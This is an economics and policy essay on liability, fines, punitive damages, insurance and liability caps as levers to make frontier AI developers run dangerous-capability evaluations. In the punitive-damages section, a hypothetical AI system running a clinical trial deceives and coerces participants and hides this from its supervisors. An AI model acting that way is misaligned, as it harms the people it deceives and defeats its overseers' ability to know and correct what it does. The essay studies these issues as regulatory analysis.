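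In the running example, if the developer believes that all the probabilities of harm are a tenth of their true values, the penalty needed to make it test rises from $25 billion to $250 billion. A regulator could try to correct for this by charging optimists more, but it can't observe what developers believe, and Guerreiro and colleagues point out that developers would pretend to be pessimists to pay less. They recommend that regulators require limited testing and then use the results to decide on wider release. This approach is much closer to a mandated evaluation than to liability.

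### Does liability make a developer want to know?

Testing can reveal that a model is dangerous in time to fix it, but it can also create a document that victims' lawyers will use in court. The economic literature began with the benefit of testing. Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus (2026), in *Regulation and responsible innovation*, credit Shavell with showing in 1992 that strict liability motivates firms to investigate their products and prevents harm, provided that firms can get a conclusive answer for a fixed payment. Later work by Friehe and Schulte found inefficiencies when the answer may be inconclusive, as the result of a dangerous-capability evaluation often is.

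Figueroa and colleagues study a firm that divides its resources between developing a product and investigating its harms. Any findings become public. The regulator acts only once the product is on the market, and can fine the firm only with proof that the product is harmful. If the expected harm is modest, the regulator lets an uninvestigated product stay on sale, so evidence of harm would only get the firm fined. If the expected harm is large, the regulator bans uninvestigated products, but fines products with known harms so heavily that the firm wouldn't profit from investigating. In both cases the firm doesn't investigate.

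These fines depend on what people know about the product. Under strict liability for damage, by contrast, a developer that avoids finding out about a danger still pays when the damage occurs. The difference is smaller if test results help victims win their cases or lead juries to award more. Lee, in *Information acquisition and liability for unknowable risk*, studies a seller that is strictly liable for harm that nobody could have known about before the first customers suffered it. Lee finds that the seller may test too much in secret, so that it can drop or fix a harmful product before the public notices, or test too little, because a whistle-blower might leak a bad result.

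Secret testing would still make AI models safer, but regulators and other developers would not learn the findings. The bigger worry is that developers will avoid testing because they fear the results will leak. A law could reduce that fear by making the penalty smaller for developers that tested properly.

### Poggi and Strulovici's model

Poggi and Strulovici work out what such a law could achieve. In their model, a firm has a product that is either safe or dangerous, and it starts with a private estimate of the odds. It can gather evidence for as long as it likes, at a constant cost per unit of time. The evidence is a running score that drifts upward if the product is dangerous and downward if it is safe, with random noise, so the firm learns the truth only gradually. When it stops, it either launches the product or abandons it.

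A dangerous product causes damage L. The regulator can impose a penalty only if damage occurs, and the penalty can be at most l, which is less than L. A firm that launches the product earns a profit π, minus any penalty and the cost of gathering evidence. The regulator weighs the social benefit of the launch, β, against the full damage L.

If there is no penalty, the firm launches at once. If the penalty is always the maximum, l, the firm may gather evidence first, but it is willing to launch on weaker evidence than the regulator would want. Poggi and Strulovici prove that this happens whatever the firm's initial estimate, as long as

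l/π < L/β.

In other words, the firm's maximum liability must be smaller relative to its profit than the damage is relative to the social benefit. In the running example, if the damage is always traced to the firm, its maximum liability is five times its profit (l/π = 5), so the condition holds when the social benefit of the launch is less than $10 billion. The firm can therefore be too hasty even when the launch is worth several times more to the public than to the firm.

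This is partly because the developer will accept a higher chance of disaster than a regulator would. If a model would earn $1 billion and the maximum liability were $5 billion, a developer with no more evidence to gather would launch it even if it thought the chance of disaster was almost 20%. If the public benefit were $3 billion and the damage $50 billion, a regulator would refuse to allow a launch when the chance was above 6%. The developer also has less at stake, so it values further evidence less than the regulator does.

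The proposed solution is a penalty that depends on how strong the firm's evidence was when it launched. If damage occurs, a firm that launched on weak evidence pays the maximum, and the penalty falls in steps as the evidence gets stronger. Each reduction is just large enough to make it worthwhile for the firm to keep testing up to that step. The regulator can get firms to collect any amount of evidence above what a flat maximum penalty would produce, as long as it asks for more from firms that start out more worried. One published schedule works as well as a menu of contracts tailored to each firm's private information, so the regulator doesn't need to know how worried each firm is, and firms don't need to report anything in advance.

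This result assumes that the penalty can be negative, meaning that the state pays the developer. Suppose instead that, in the running example, a developer whose model does the damage pays $5 billion if it skipped the test and nothing if it ran it. The expected deterrent rises from $20 million to $25 million, because testing now removes the whole expected penalty instead of four fifths of it. To close the remaining gap of $75 million with this kind of schedule, the state would have to pay a developer that tested tens of billions of dollars after its model had caused a catastrophe, which no legislature would agree to. A discount for good testing is a sensible feature of a liability law, but it can't do much to make a developer test when its assets are this small compared with the harm.

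The other main finding is that, under any reasonable schedule of this kind, a firm that starts out thinking its product is riskier gathers at least as much evidence before launching as a less worried firm. A firm that knew its product was safe would launch immediately, so further testing helps a firm only if its product is dangerous, and a worried firm considers that more likely. This is reassuring if developers' worries are well founded, but if they aren't, the most complacent developer will still test least.

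The pattern depends on punishing firms only when damage occurs. Poggi and Strulovici construct an example in which the regulator instead charges a launch fee that is based on the firm's evidence and owed whether or not damage follows. The firm with the safe product collects strong evidence, which is easier for it because its results tend to be favourable, while the firm with the dangerous product launches on weaker evidence. A fine for inadequate testing is also owed regardless of damage, so a regulator that relies on such fines can't assume that the riskiest developers will test most.

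In the model, the regulator also sees exactly how strong the firm's evidence was after harm occurs. A real court would need reliable test records, which might be years old and would come from a developer with a strong incentive to present the most flattering ones. Rewarding good testing therefore brings back some of the difficulty of inspection, but only in the few cases that end in harm.

### Punitive damages for near misses

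Weil proposes to address judgment-proofness by collecting money earlier, from accidents small enough for the developer to pay for. Courts sometimes award *punitive damages* on top of victims' compensation. Weil wants them to do this when an AI system causes a limited accident that could easily have been a catastrophe, and to base the amount on the catastrophe the developer risked.

In his example, an AI system runs a clinical trial. It can't find enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part, and hides this from its supervisors. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, or $10 million in total. The court also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, which is an expected harm of $2 billion. Split among the hundred participants, that would give each another $20 million in punitive damages.

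The idea works because small accidents are more common than large ones. Suppose the untested model in the running example has a 10% chance of causing a serious but limited accident, the evaluation reduces that chance to 2%, and the accident is always traced to the developer. Punitive damages of $1.25 billion would then be enough to make the developer test the model, and it could afford them.

If near misses were rarer, with chances of 1% and 0.2%, the same arithmetic would require damages of $12.5 billion, which the developer can't pay. Weil's clinical-trial example leaves out the chance of a near miss. If only one deployment in ten ended in a lawsuit, a developer would expect to pay $200 million for a $2 billion risk, so the award would need to be $20 billion. Weil accepts that the method fails if developers think warning shots are unlikely.

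Developers could also learn to prevent the small accidents that warn of a catastrophe without making the catastrophe itself less likely. When a reader raised this in the comments on Weil's summary, Weil agreed that it was a potential problem. He would award punitive damages only where the cheapest way to prevent the small accident would also have reduced the larger risk, and would give heavy weight to how closely the accident and that risk are connected.

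Chen and Hua, in *Product Safety in the Age of AI*, reach a similar conclusion with a formal model of products such as self-driving cars, which can cause ordinary accidents and also carry an extreme risk of harm that no company could pay for. Making the company pay more than the actual harm in ordinary accidents can improve welfare, even when it discourages research. It can produce the efficient outcome if the company's research lowers AI's risks in general, but not if the research targets only the extreme risk. In a later version of the paper, Chen and Hua add that regulation limiting the extreme risk can do better in that case. Dangerous-capability evaluations seem closer to this second case, because testing whether a model can help someone make a pathogen does little to prevent the everyday accidents that people sue over.

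The legal obstacles are serious too. American courts normally require malice or recklessness before they award punitive damages, and they dislike awards that are a large multiple of the compensation, as in Weil's example, where the multiple is 200. There is no precedent for basing punitive damages on harm that never happened, and Weil considers legislation a more likely route than court decisions.

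A jury would also have to estimate the probability of the catastrophe. In the example, the punitive damages would be $200 million if the jury put the chance at 0.02% instead of 0.2%, and $20 billion if it put the chance at 2%. Weil replies that every policy for reducing AI risk depends on some estimate of that risk, and that a jury at least knows how the system failed. This is true, but a regulator can order a test based on a rough judgement that the risk is too high, whereas a jury needs a specific figure. Experts could easily disagree about that figure by a factor of a hundred.

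### Compulsory insurance

A legislature could instead require developers to carry insurance before they deploy a model. Weil also supports this, and would require more coverage for models with more dangerous capabilities. A developer couldn't deploy unless it persuaded an insurer to sell it an affordable policy or its investors to put up enough capital.

Suppose the developer in the running example must buy $25 billion of cover. Ignoring the insurer's own costs and profit, a fair premium would be $125 million for an untested model and $25 million for a tested one. Testing would save the developer $100 million on its premium, exactly what it would otherwise gain by not testing. It must pay the premium at release, so it can't use bankruptcy to avoid paying, and the premium is the same even if the developer thinks the insurer overestimates the risk. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance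 for Catastrophic Losses*, considers it important that the premium doesn't depend on the developer's own view of the risk, because the companies that get ahead in a race are likely to be those that most underestimate the risks.

But the insurer has to be able to tell the two models apart. Otherwise it will charge the same premium for both, and the developer will have no reason to test. Insurance could then make matters worse, because the insurer would pay for damage that used to fall partly on the developer, a problem economists call *moral hazard*. If the insurer were only as accurate as the inspectors in the example, who catch half of the violators and wrongly accuse one in twenty of the rest, testing would save a developer an average of $45 million instead of $100 million. Compulsory insurance mostly hands the inspection to a private company, but that company has its own money at risk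 and can refuse to sell a policy until the developer has satisfied it.

Insurers have a mixed record as inspectors. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, describes insurers that audited their customers, enforced private safety codes and paid for safety research. Others underpriced their policies to win market share, or encouraged customers to comply only superficially and hide information. Trout, who works for a company that underwrites AI risks, concludes that a broad insurance mandate would be a poor choice for frontier AI. He prefers a narrow mandate that covers only catastrophic risks and encourages the few major developers to form a specialised insurer, ideally a jointly owned one. Under his proposal, a developer could not satisfy the mandate with a pure captive, an insurer owned solely by the company it insures.

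Insurers might not sell these policies. Guerreiro and colleagues mention that major insurers have recently tried to exclude AI liabilities from ordinary corporate policies. If no insurer offers $25 billion of cover, a law that requires it effectively bans deployment by all developers except those rich enough to insure themselves.

Benjamin Gil Friedman has suggested in Lawfare that when a catastrophe costs more than the responsible company can pay, the other frontier developers could be jointly liable for the rest. Five developers with $5 billion each could then pay the $25 billion in the running example. A developer that skipped its test would still lose only $5 billion, so any extra deterrence would have to come from its rivals, who would together have $20 billion at stake. They would need access to its test records to act on that incentive, and a developer would be especially reluctant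 to share those with competitors.

### The nuclear model

The closest precedent is nuclear power. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limits what American nuclear operators must pay after an accident and requires them to insure themselves up to the limit. The public largely bears the risk of any damage above that limit.

Trout's earlier paper proposes something similar for AI accidents that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. The developer's liability would be strict, so nobody would have to prove fault, and exclusive, so victims could sue only the developer and not, for example, the business using the model. Liability would also be limited, and developers would have to insure up to the limit. Because bankruptcy already limits what developers pay, this would raise the amount at stake if the legal limit were far above their assets. Trout argues that premiums would be prohibitive without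 a limit. He also doubts that a limit far above, say, $200 billion would make developers more careful, and expects that it would mainly make them do less.

*Strict Liability, Capped Strict Liability, and Care Effort under Asymmetric Information* (Mondello, 2012) offers some theoretical support for limiting liability. In its model, the regulator knows neither how wealthy the operators of a risky activity are nor how efficiently they can take care, and capped liability is more efficient than uncapped liability.

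In the running example, any limit of $25 billion or more would preserve the incentive to test, as long as the insurer can see whether the developer tested. A limit of $10 billion would reduce the saving on the premium to $40 million, so the developer would skip the test.

Trout is impressed by how closely nuclear insurers supervise their customers. The insurers have little accident data, so they model how accidents could happen and send specialised engineers to inspect the plants. The utilities also run their own inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. It once got a utility's chief executive and chief operating officer dismissed by telling the company's board and the federal regulator that the two executives had ignored warnings.

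Weil rejects the comparison because engineers know how to make a nuclear plant safe and the government can write rules that ensure it, while nobody knows how to do this for arbitrarily capable AI systems. Weil therefore wants developers or their insurers, rather than the public, to bear the risk of the worst outcomes. This objection is strongest for catastrophes that cost far more than the limit. But neither the developer nor any insurer could pay for those under Weil's scheme either, except through punitive damages in earlier, smaller cases. Unless near misses turn out to be common, the two proposals therefore differ less in practice than in principle.

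### Evidence from Texas oil wells

The best field evidence that compulsory cover changes the behaviour of judgment-proof firms comes from oil and gas. When a well runs dry, its operator is supposed to plug it so that it doesn't contaminate groundwater. A small operator could avoid the cost by going bankrupt and leaving an "orphan" well. In 2001 Texas passed a law requiring all operators to have a bond, a financial guarantee from a third party. According to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019), the bond's price depended on the operator's safety record and ability to cover environmental costs.

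In *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, Boomhower (2019) used the rule's gradual introduction as a natural experiment. Each operator had to comply when it renewed its annual licence, between March 2002 and February 2003. The state had assigned the renewal months, operators couldn't change them, and firms with different months were alike in output and number of leases. Boomhower could therefore measure the effect on output by comparing firms that already needed a bond with similar firms that didn't need one yet. To estimate how many firms left the industry, he compared exit rates before and after the rule took effect.

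The rule drove many small firms out. In an online appendix, Boomhower estimates that the share of operators leaving the industry that year was 5 to 7 percentage points above the usual rate of about 10%. Among the smallest fifth of firms, the exit rate rose to 28% from 17% the year before, while among the largest fifth it stayed at 7%. Firms in the smallest four fifths that got a bond reduced their output by about 5%, and Boomhower found no measurable drop at licence renewal in the surrounding years. Most of the lost production moved to larger firms with better environmental records.

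The environment benefited too. Departing firms left behind about 16 orphan wells a month before the rule and about 3 a month after it. Orphan wells per lease fell by 65%. Violations of water-protection rules fell by about a quarter, mostly among small firms. Blowouts, which are uncontrolled escapes of oil or gas from a well, fell by 69%.

Like the exit estimates, these environmental figures compare Texas before and after the rule rather than firms with and without a bond in the same month, so other changes at the time could have affected them. Boomhower checked both sets of estimates against neighbouring Louisiana, which had no such rule change. In that comparison, the rule raised exits by 7.5 percentage points and reduced blowouts by 51%, and the drop in orphan wells was almost the same as in the Texas-only estimate. Texas also changed other oil and gas rules in those two years, but those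 changes were mostly procedural and unlikely to have had such effects.

The study strongly suggests that small firms had been careless because they could escape their debts through bankruptcy, and that making someone else answerable for those debts reduced the damage. It provides less evidence about whether an insurer could do the same for frontier AI. Oil companies had track records that a guarantor could look up, and plugging a well is a familiar job with a known range of costs. AI developers have caused no catastrophes, so an insurer would have no record of such losses from which to calculate a premium. Much of the improvement in Texas also came from bad operators leaving, and a government may not want to lose several of its country's few frontier developers.

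Later research shows how companies get around such rules. *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners* (Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman, 2026) finds that oil and gas companies often sell low-revenue wells, especially to low-revenue firms, and that the wells they sell are less likely to get plugged. An AI developer could similarly license a risky model to a thinly funded company that then releases it. Guarantees can also be too small. Ho's *Managing Environmental Liability* found that in eleven of thirteen states, the required bonds didn't cover the average cost of plugging an orphan well.

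Compliance-based penalties can also be less effective against judgment-proof firms. *Too Liable To Regulate* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2026) describes American regulators who decline to enforce clean-up laws against coal and gas companies, apparently because enforcement could push the companies into liquidation and leave taxpayers with the abandoned mines and wells.

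## Which kind of penalty gives the regulator more control, and which can be imposed?

In the running example, a fine of about $222 million for breaking the rule makes the developer test its model. A penalty for harm would have to be $25 billion to have the same effect, and the developer can pay only $5 billion. The fine is much easier to impose, but it gives every developer the same reason to test, even those whose models are nearly harmless.

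Suppose a safer developer's model has a 0.01% chance of causing the $50 billion harm without the evaluation and a 0.002% chance with it. The $100 million evaluation would reduce expected harm by only $4 million. If developers always paid for all the harm they caused, the safer developer wouldn't test, but the developer in the running example would, because testing would save it $400 million in expected damages. A well-informed regulator would want the same outcome. The fine makes both developers test, which wastes $96 million in the safer developer's case.

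How much this matters depends on the mix of developers. When the developer in the running example tests, society gains a net $300 million. Requiring every developer to test is therefore worthwhile if at least about a quarter of the models under the rule are as dangerous as that developer's. Lawmakers can make this more likely by covering only the most capable models, or by exempting a developer that can show its model is weaker than one that has already passed.

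Real penalties for harm don't sort developers nearly this well. A developer that had to pay for all the harm it caused would test whenever its untested model had at least a 0.25% chance of causing the harm, which is also when testing becomes worthwhile for society. If the developer can pay only $5 billion and someone traces the harm to it only half the time, it will test only when the chance is at least 5%, so both developers in the example would skip the test.

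The argument for sorting also assumes that a developer knows its model is nearly harmless, but developers usually find that out by running a dangerous-capability evaluation. Sometimes a developer has good evidence before the evaluation, such as results from a larger model trained on the same data. Without such evidence, its belief that the model is nearly harmless may just be optimism.

### Shavell's comparison

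Shavell (1984) argues in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* that the better approach depends on who knows more about the risk, whether the responsible party can pay for the harm, whether it might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run. For catastrophic harm from AI, the responsible party might be unable to pay or might escape a lawsuit, and both possibilities favour compliance-based penalties. Running costs favour harm-based ones. Knowledge could favour either, because a developer knows more about its model but a government may know more about the people who would misuse it.

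A formal version of the argument, covering everything except running costs, comes from Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*. Each party can spend an amount x on care, which lowers the probability of an accident, p(x). Parties differ in how much harm, h, an accident would do. Each party knows its own h, but the regulator knows only how h varies across the population. The best level of care for a party is the one that minimises

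x + p(x)h.

Under liability, a party with assets y that faces a lawsuit with probability q instead minimises

x + p(x) × q × min(h, y).

A party facing liability takes more care if it could do more harm, at least until the harm exceeds its assets, but it takes too little care overall. A regulator can't tell parties apart, so it sets one standard for all of them. The best standard is the right level of care for a party that could do an average amount of harm, so parties that pose smaller risks take too much care and those that pose larger risks take too little. Regulation therefore has the advantage over liability when parties are similar, or when they have few assets or are unlikely to be sued.

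In Shavell's numerical example, the harm is equally likely to be any amount from $10,000 to $100,000. A regulator relying on the standard alone would make everyone spend $86.12 on care.

| Each party's assets | Chance of a lawsuit | Better approach if only one is available | Best standard if both are in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| $80,000 | 90% | Liability | $70 |
| $70,000 | 65% | Liability | $76 |
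| $60,000 | 50% | Regulation | $86.12 |

When the parties have assets of $70,000 or $80,000, combining a standard with liability is better than using either alone. Liability makes the riskier parties do more than the standard requires, so the regulator can lower the standard and spare the safer parties some unnecessary expense. When the parties have assets of $60,000, liability is too weak to make anyone exceed the standard, so adding it changes nothing.

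Liability is weaker still for the developer in the running example, which would on average pay 5% of the harm it did, compared with 30% for a party with $60,000 that did $100,000 of harm. Shavell's model therefore implies that liability would add nothing to a mandated evaluation if every party meets the standard. Shavell expected imperfect enforcement to make no essential difference to the analysis, but here it does, because if inspectors miss half of the violators, even weak liability helps by making violations less attractive.

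### When the regulator knows more

Shavell also considers a regulator with information that the parties lack. The harm is now the sum of two amounts. Only the party knows the first, which is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $90,000. Only the regulator knows the second, which is the same for everyone and could be $0, $10,000 or $20,000. Each party has $80,000, faces a 90% chance of a lawsuit, and acts as if the second amount were $10,000, its average.

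If they are right, the best standard alongside liability is $70, as before. If the regulator knows that the second part is $20,000, it should raise the standard to $81. If the second part is zero, it should set no standard, because the parties are already more careful than they need to be. In all three cases, liability alone still does better than regulation alone. The regulator's extra knowledge is a reason to add a standard, but not necessarily to give up liability where it is strong.

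Shavell argues that the regulator's information may be too complex or technical to pass on to the parties. In AI, secrecy could be another obstacle. A government that knows at which step in making a pathogen most would-be attackers fail has good reason not to publish that information, but could have its own staff test whether models help with that step.

Compliance-based fines also have an advantage when developers are too optimistic about the safety of their models. Even a developer that is certain its model is harmless can be fined if an inspector finds that it skipped the test. Its response to the fine depends on what it believes about the inspector, and it probably has better evidence about inspectors than about catastrophes that have never happened.

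### Harm that nobody can undo

No penalty deters every developer. Under a harm-based penalty, the state may not learn that deterrence failed until the damage occurs. An inspection before release can reveal the problem while the regulator can still keep the model off the market.

No formal model yet seems to compare the two penalties for frontier AI when inspectors make mistakes. The closest is probably in *Regulating Algorithms* (Gillis, Nelson and Spiess, 2024), which concerns algorithms such as those lenders use to approve loans. In the model, a firm trains an algorithm on data and then deploys it in conditions the firm can't fully predict. The regulator can write a rule about how the firm may use the data, about the finished algorithm, or about the results after deployment. The regulator also chooses when to check compliance, which can be later than the stage the rule covers.

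A rule about results may punish a lender for bad luck, because the number of borrowers who default depends on who applies and how the economy does, as well as on the lender's algorithm. A rule about the finished algorithm targets a decision the lender made, and the regulator can check the algorithm before anyone gets hurt. That check may take more work, because the regulator has to examine a complicated system instead of counting defaults. Gillis and colleagues show with an example that the extra work can be worthwhile.

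Luck is less of a problem for a risk-neutral developer that can pay for any accident. For most companies, the risk of a bankrupting accident is different from a predictable annual cost, even if the average cost is the same.

Preventing harm depends on checking early, which a compliance-based penalty doesn't guarantee. If the inspector arrives six months after release, the fine may also come too late. This matters most when a developer publishes its model's weights, because nobody can recall the copies. In Guerreiro and colleagues' model, if a release is irreversible, the regulator should decide at the outset whether to allow it, because a trial release can't be used to decide whether to withdraw the system.

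### Limits on each penalty

The table compares the practical limits using the running example, again assuming the developer discounts future payments at 10% a year.

| Limit | Fine for breaking the rule | Penalty for harm |
|---|---|---|
| Size needed | $222 million | $25 billion |
| Size compared with what the developer can pay | 4% | 500% |
| Size needed allowing for delay | $244 million after one year | $65 billion after ten years |
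| What the state or the victims must prove | The developer's testing or reporting fell short | The harm happened and this developer's model caused it |
| Legal proportionality | Harder to defend when detection is poor | Easier to defend, since the damage is larger than the penalty |
| Expected cost to a compliant developer, which could make it leave | $11 million | $25 million, if it could pay in full |

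The developer's limited assets are the main obstacle to the harm-based penalty. Proportionality matters more for the fine, because courts and legislators generally want a penalty to fit the offence, and a developer that breaks the rule may not have hurt anyone. This is manageable in the running example, where the fine is $222 million and skipping the evaluation adds $400 million to expected harm. But if q1 exceeded q0 by 0.05, the fine would have to be $2 billion, or five times the added harm. If a court refused to uphold any fine larger than the added harm, the gap between q1 and q0 would have to be at least 0.25. Better inspections widen that gap, so they also make the fine easier to defend.

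The developer here seems unlikely to leave the market under either penalty because it earns $1 billion from lawful deployment. A company that does leave escapes future fines for breaking the rule, but its model may still do damage in that market, for example if criminals abroad use it in a cyberattack. Victims might still have a claim, but it is difficult to collect money from a foreign company with no local assets.

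Some sanctions, such as refusing to approve a developer's next model, don't depend on what the developer can pay today. *Certified Safe* (2024) proposes that regulators approve frontier models in stages. It compares AI developers with drug companies, which have a strong incentive to behave well because they need the regulator to approve their next products. A frontier developer would also soon need approval for a new model, because competitors overtake its best one within about a year. The paper concludes that firms would try to evade the rules only in extraordinary circumstances.

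Suppose a sanction barred the developer in the running example from releasing its next model, which would also have earned $1 billion. A violator would expect to lose $500 million and a compliant developer $50 million. The difference is far more than the $100 million gain from cheating, and the sanction can be imposed even if the developer has no money in the bank. However, the threat is weak against a developer that is about to close or that thinks its current model will decide the race. A developer that wrongly loses a year of business could fail, so this sanction needs stronger evidence than a modest fine does.

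### Checking only after something goes wrong

Inspectors have to check developers whether or not harm occurs, while courts get involved only when it does. Shavell describes an extreme case in which proper care removes all risk of harm. If liability makes everyone take that care, there are no accidents or lawsuits and the liability system costs nothing to run, whereas a regulator would still have to pay for inspections.

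A negligence rule keeps some of this advantage even though courts have to judge the developer's conduct, because they examine it only after harm. Shavell makes this argument in *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation*. If a full examination of a developer's testing cost $10 million, examining every release would cost that much each time. Examining a compliant developer only after a catastrophe would cost an average of $20,000 per release, since its chance of causing one is 0.2%. Because examinations would be so rare, the authorities could afford to make each one much more thorough.

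On its own, this doesn't help with the developer in the running example, which can still pay only $5 billion.

A regulator could instead keep the fine for breaking the rule but inspect only after smaller accidents. Suppose, as in the earlier example of punitive damages, that an untested model has a 10% chance of causing a serious but limited accident and a tested one has a 2% chance. If every such accident triggers an inspection, and inspectors still catch half of the violators and wrongly condemn one in twenty compliant developers, the chance of being fined is 0.05 for a violator (q1) and 0.001 for a compliant developer (q0). The smallest fine that deters violations is then about $2 billion, which the developer can pay.

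That fine is nine times the original one, but a compliant developer expects to lose only about $2 million to mistaken fines instead of $11 million. The regulator also inspects only one in fifty compliant releases. These improvements are possible because an accident is five times as likely if the developer skipped the test, which makes it evidence of a violation.

The drawbacks are serious for frontier AI. A $2 billion fine is harder to justify as proportionate, developers would have a strong reason to hide accidents, and a catastrophe might happen before any smaller accident. A sensible compromise would be to give every developer a basic check before release and a much deeper one after an accident.

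### Mistakes by courts

Courts make mistakes too, and fear of a wrong judgment can keep useful products off the market. Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2009), in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, study when a regulator can reduce this problem. Some firms in their model are unsafe and should take a precaution that would be wasted on safe firms. All firms create more value for society than they earn, and the government can't subsidise them. After an accident, the court can see whether the firm took the precaution but sometimes misjudges whether the firm needed to.

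When firms don't receive the full social value of their products, damages high enough to make unsafe firms careful may drive out some safe ones. To prevent this, a regulator can classify firms in advance, and courts can order lower damages, or none, against those it classified as safe. The regulator makes mistakes, so this is worthwhile only if its classifications are accurate enough. Full immunity is best if even an unsafe firm that takes no precautions does more good than harm. Otherwise the courts should reduce damages without eliminating them. If firms did receive the full social value of their products, no regulator would be needed, because making firms pay for all the harm they cause would produce the best outcome.

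Schwartzstein and Shleifer also find that fining firms when no accident has happened is not the best policy in their model. Safe firms are less exposed to mistaken penalties if they pay only after an accident has happened and a court has ruled against them.

The running example shows how large this benefit can be. Suppose victims always sue and courts misjudge one in ten developers of each type. Damages of about $11 billion would make the developer test its AI system. A safe developer with a 0.2% chance of causing an accident would expect to lose about $2 million to mistaken judgments, much less than the $11 million that a compliant developer expects to lose to mistaken fines. But the theoretical model sets no limit on what firms can pay, and $11 billion is more than twice what this developer has. The argument against fines is therefore much stronger for ordinary accidents than for catastrophes.

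American law is divided on whether a regulator's approval should protect a company from lawsuits. Schwartzstein and Shleifer note that the Supreme Court has held that Food and Drug Administration approval shields the makers of medical devices but not of drugs.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes such protection for AI developers. Developers that chose certification by a government-licensed private body would not be liable in tort when other people misused their models. According to a summary of the proposal, *Liability for misuse of models*, the private body would audit developers once a year and could revoke the protection for non-compliance. Reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent developers would lose it too.

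Losing the protection is in effect a compliance-based penalty, and its size depends on the liability the developer would otherwise face. In the running example, a developer that doesn't test expects to pay $25 million for harm. It wouldn't spend $100 million on testing to avoid that, so it would need another reason to seek certification, such as winning over cautious customers. Fear of mistaken judgments is also a weak reason to protect a developer that would lose $2 million of its $1 billion profit to them, though it is a better reason to protect a small developer that gives its model away and earns almost nothing from it.

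### Combining the penalties

Developers may also be unsure how much testing a court will expect. Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen (1987) show in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation* that this uncertainty can lead a firm facing a negligence claim to take too much or too little care. Extra care reduces both the expected harm that the firm might have to pay for and the chance that a court finds it negligent. A firm that knows roughly how much care the court will require can almost eliminate its risk of liability with a little extra care, so it does more than it should. If the firm has very little idea, extra care changes the odds only slightly, so it does too little.

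Their example of great uncertainty is a new technology such as genetic engineering, in contrast to car accidents, where the precedents are clear. Frontier AI is presumably closer to genetic engineering, which suggests that negligence claims alone would produce too little testing.

A minimum legal standard helps by ruling out the lowest standards that a court might apply. Suppose a developer thinks a court is equally likely to expect anything from four to sixteen weeks of testing. If the developer tests for eight weeks, it has a 67% chance of falling short, and each extra week reduces that chance by about 8 percentage points. If the law requires at least seven weeks, the court will expect between seven and sixteen. Eight weeks of testing then has an 89% chance of falling short, and each extra week reduces that chance by about 11 points. The developer therefore has more reason to do extra testing,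 even though it already exceeds the legal minimum.

For this reason, Kolstad and colleagues find that a minimum standard combined with negligence should normally be lower than the ideal level of care. They also warn that a minimum standard makes things worse if firms are already too careful. Their model assumes that firms can pay for the harm and that the regulator enforces the standard perfectly. This result doesn't justify weakening a mandated evaluation for catastrophic risks, because the developer's liability for those risks is too small to make up for a weaker evaluation. A lower minimum makes more sense for everyday harms that developers can afford to pay for.

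Guerreiro and colleagues at first reached a similar conclusion about AI, but later changed it. In the November 2023 version of their paper, they found that neither mandatory testing nor regulatory approval was enough by itself. Mandatory testing combined with liability came close to the best outcome if testing was cheap, even when developers couldn't pay for all the harm.

In the May 2026 version, a mandatory trial with a limited number of users, followed by the regulator's decision on wider release, achieves the best outcome without any liability. It still does so if developers can't owe more than their sales revenue, but making them pay for actual harm fails under that limit. According to the paper, liability works well when developers know much more about the risks than the regulator does, the two sides largely agree about those risks, and courts can enforce the damages.

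The newer result depends on strong assumptions. It assumes a single developer, trials with no fixed cost, and a best outcome defined by society's beliefs about the risk. It also assumes that everyone sees the trial results and that the developer can't evade the limit on users. The analysis therefore leaves out the misreporting that inspectors are supposed to catch. If a developer can mislead the regulator about its test results, liability becomes useful again, because damages depend on what the AI model did rather than what the developer reported.

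In the running example, liability alone gives the developer $20 million of the $100 million incentive it needs. A fine for breaking the rule then has to supply only the remaining $80 million:

(q1 − q0)F + $20 million ≥ $100 million.

Dividing $80 million by 0.45 gives a minimum fine of about $178 million, compared with $222 million when there is no liability.

| Situation | Smallest fine without liability | Smallest fine with liability |
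|---|---|---|
| Running example | $222 million | $178 million |
| Someone always traces the harm | $222 million | $133 million |
| Detection rate halves to 0.25 | $500 million | $400 million |
| Less accurate enforcement (q1 = 0.2, q0 = 0.1) | $1 billion | $800 million |

The combination raises the total expected cost to a developer that follows the rule by about $3 million. Its expected loss to mistaken fines falls from $11 million to $9 million, but it also expects to pay $5 million for harm that happens despite the evaluation. Victims receive that $5 million, so it isn't wasted.

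Which penalty targets violators better depends on how accurate the inspectors are. In the running example, a violator is ten times as likely as a compliant developer to be fined and five times as likely to cause the harm. For every dollar that a penalty costs a compliant developer on average, the fine adds $9 of deterrence and liability adds $4. With the less accurate enforcement in the table, a violator is only twice as likely to be fined, so the fine adds $1 and liability targets violators better.

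This can matter when a fine alone cannot deter a developer without driving it away. With less accurate enforcement and a lawful profit of $80 million, the fine must be at least $1 billion to deter the developer and at most $800 million to keep it in the market. Adding liability lowers the minimum to $800 million and the maximum to $750 million, so still no fine works. If the harm were always traced to the developer, the minimum would be $600 million and the maximum $700 million, and any fine in that range would work.

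## How often do dangerous-capability evaluations and inspections get it wrong?

The running example assumes that inspectors catch half of the developers that break the rule (q1 = 0.5) and wrongly sanction one in twenty of those that follow it (q0 = 0.05). Nobody seems to have published a real figure for either rate in frontier AI. But evaluators have described many ways their tests can mislead, and since March 2026 a few outside researchers have worked inside developers and reported what they could see. These accounts give a fair idea of which errors are common and what would reduce them.

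### Why a test gives a lower bound

Evaluations will tend to miss dangerous capabilities more often than they find ones a model doesn't have. Breaking into a test network shows that a model can do it, but a model may fail because it lacks the ability or because the evaluators gave it poor tools, too little time or too few attempts. Its score is therefore a lower bound on what it can do.

An evaluation is more likely to miss a dangerous capability when it gives the model fewer attempts. A model that succeeds at a dangerous task 10% of the time will fail five attempts in a row 59% of the time, and twelve in a row 28% of the time. Evaluators would need about 30 attempts to reduce the chance of seeing no success to 4%. A criminal who can check whether an attack worked can keep trying until one does.

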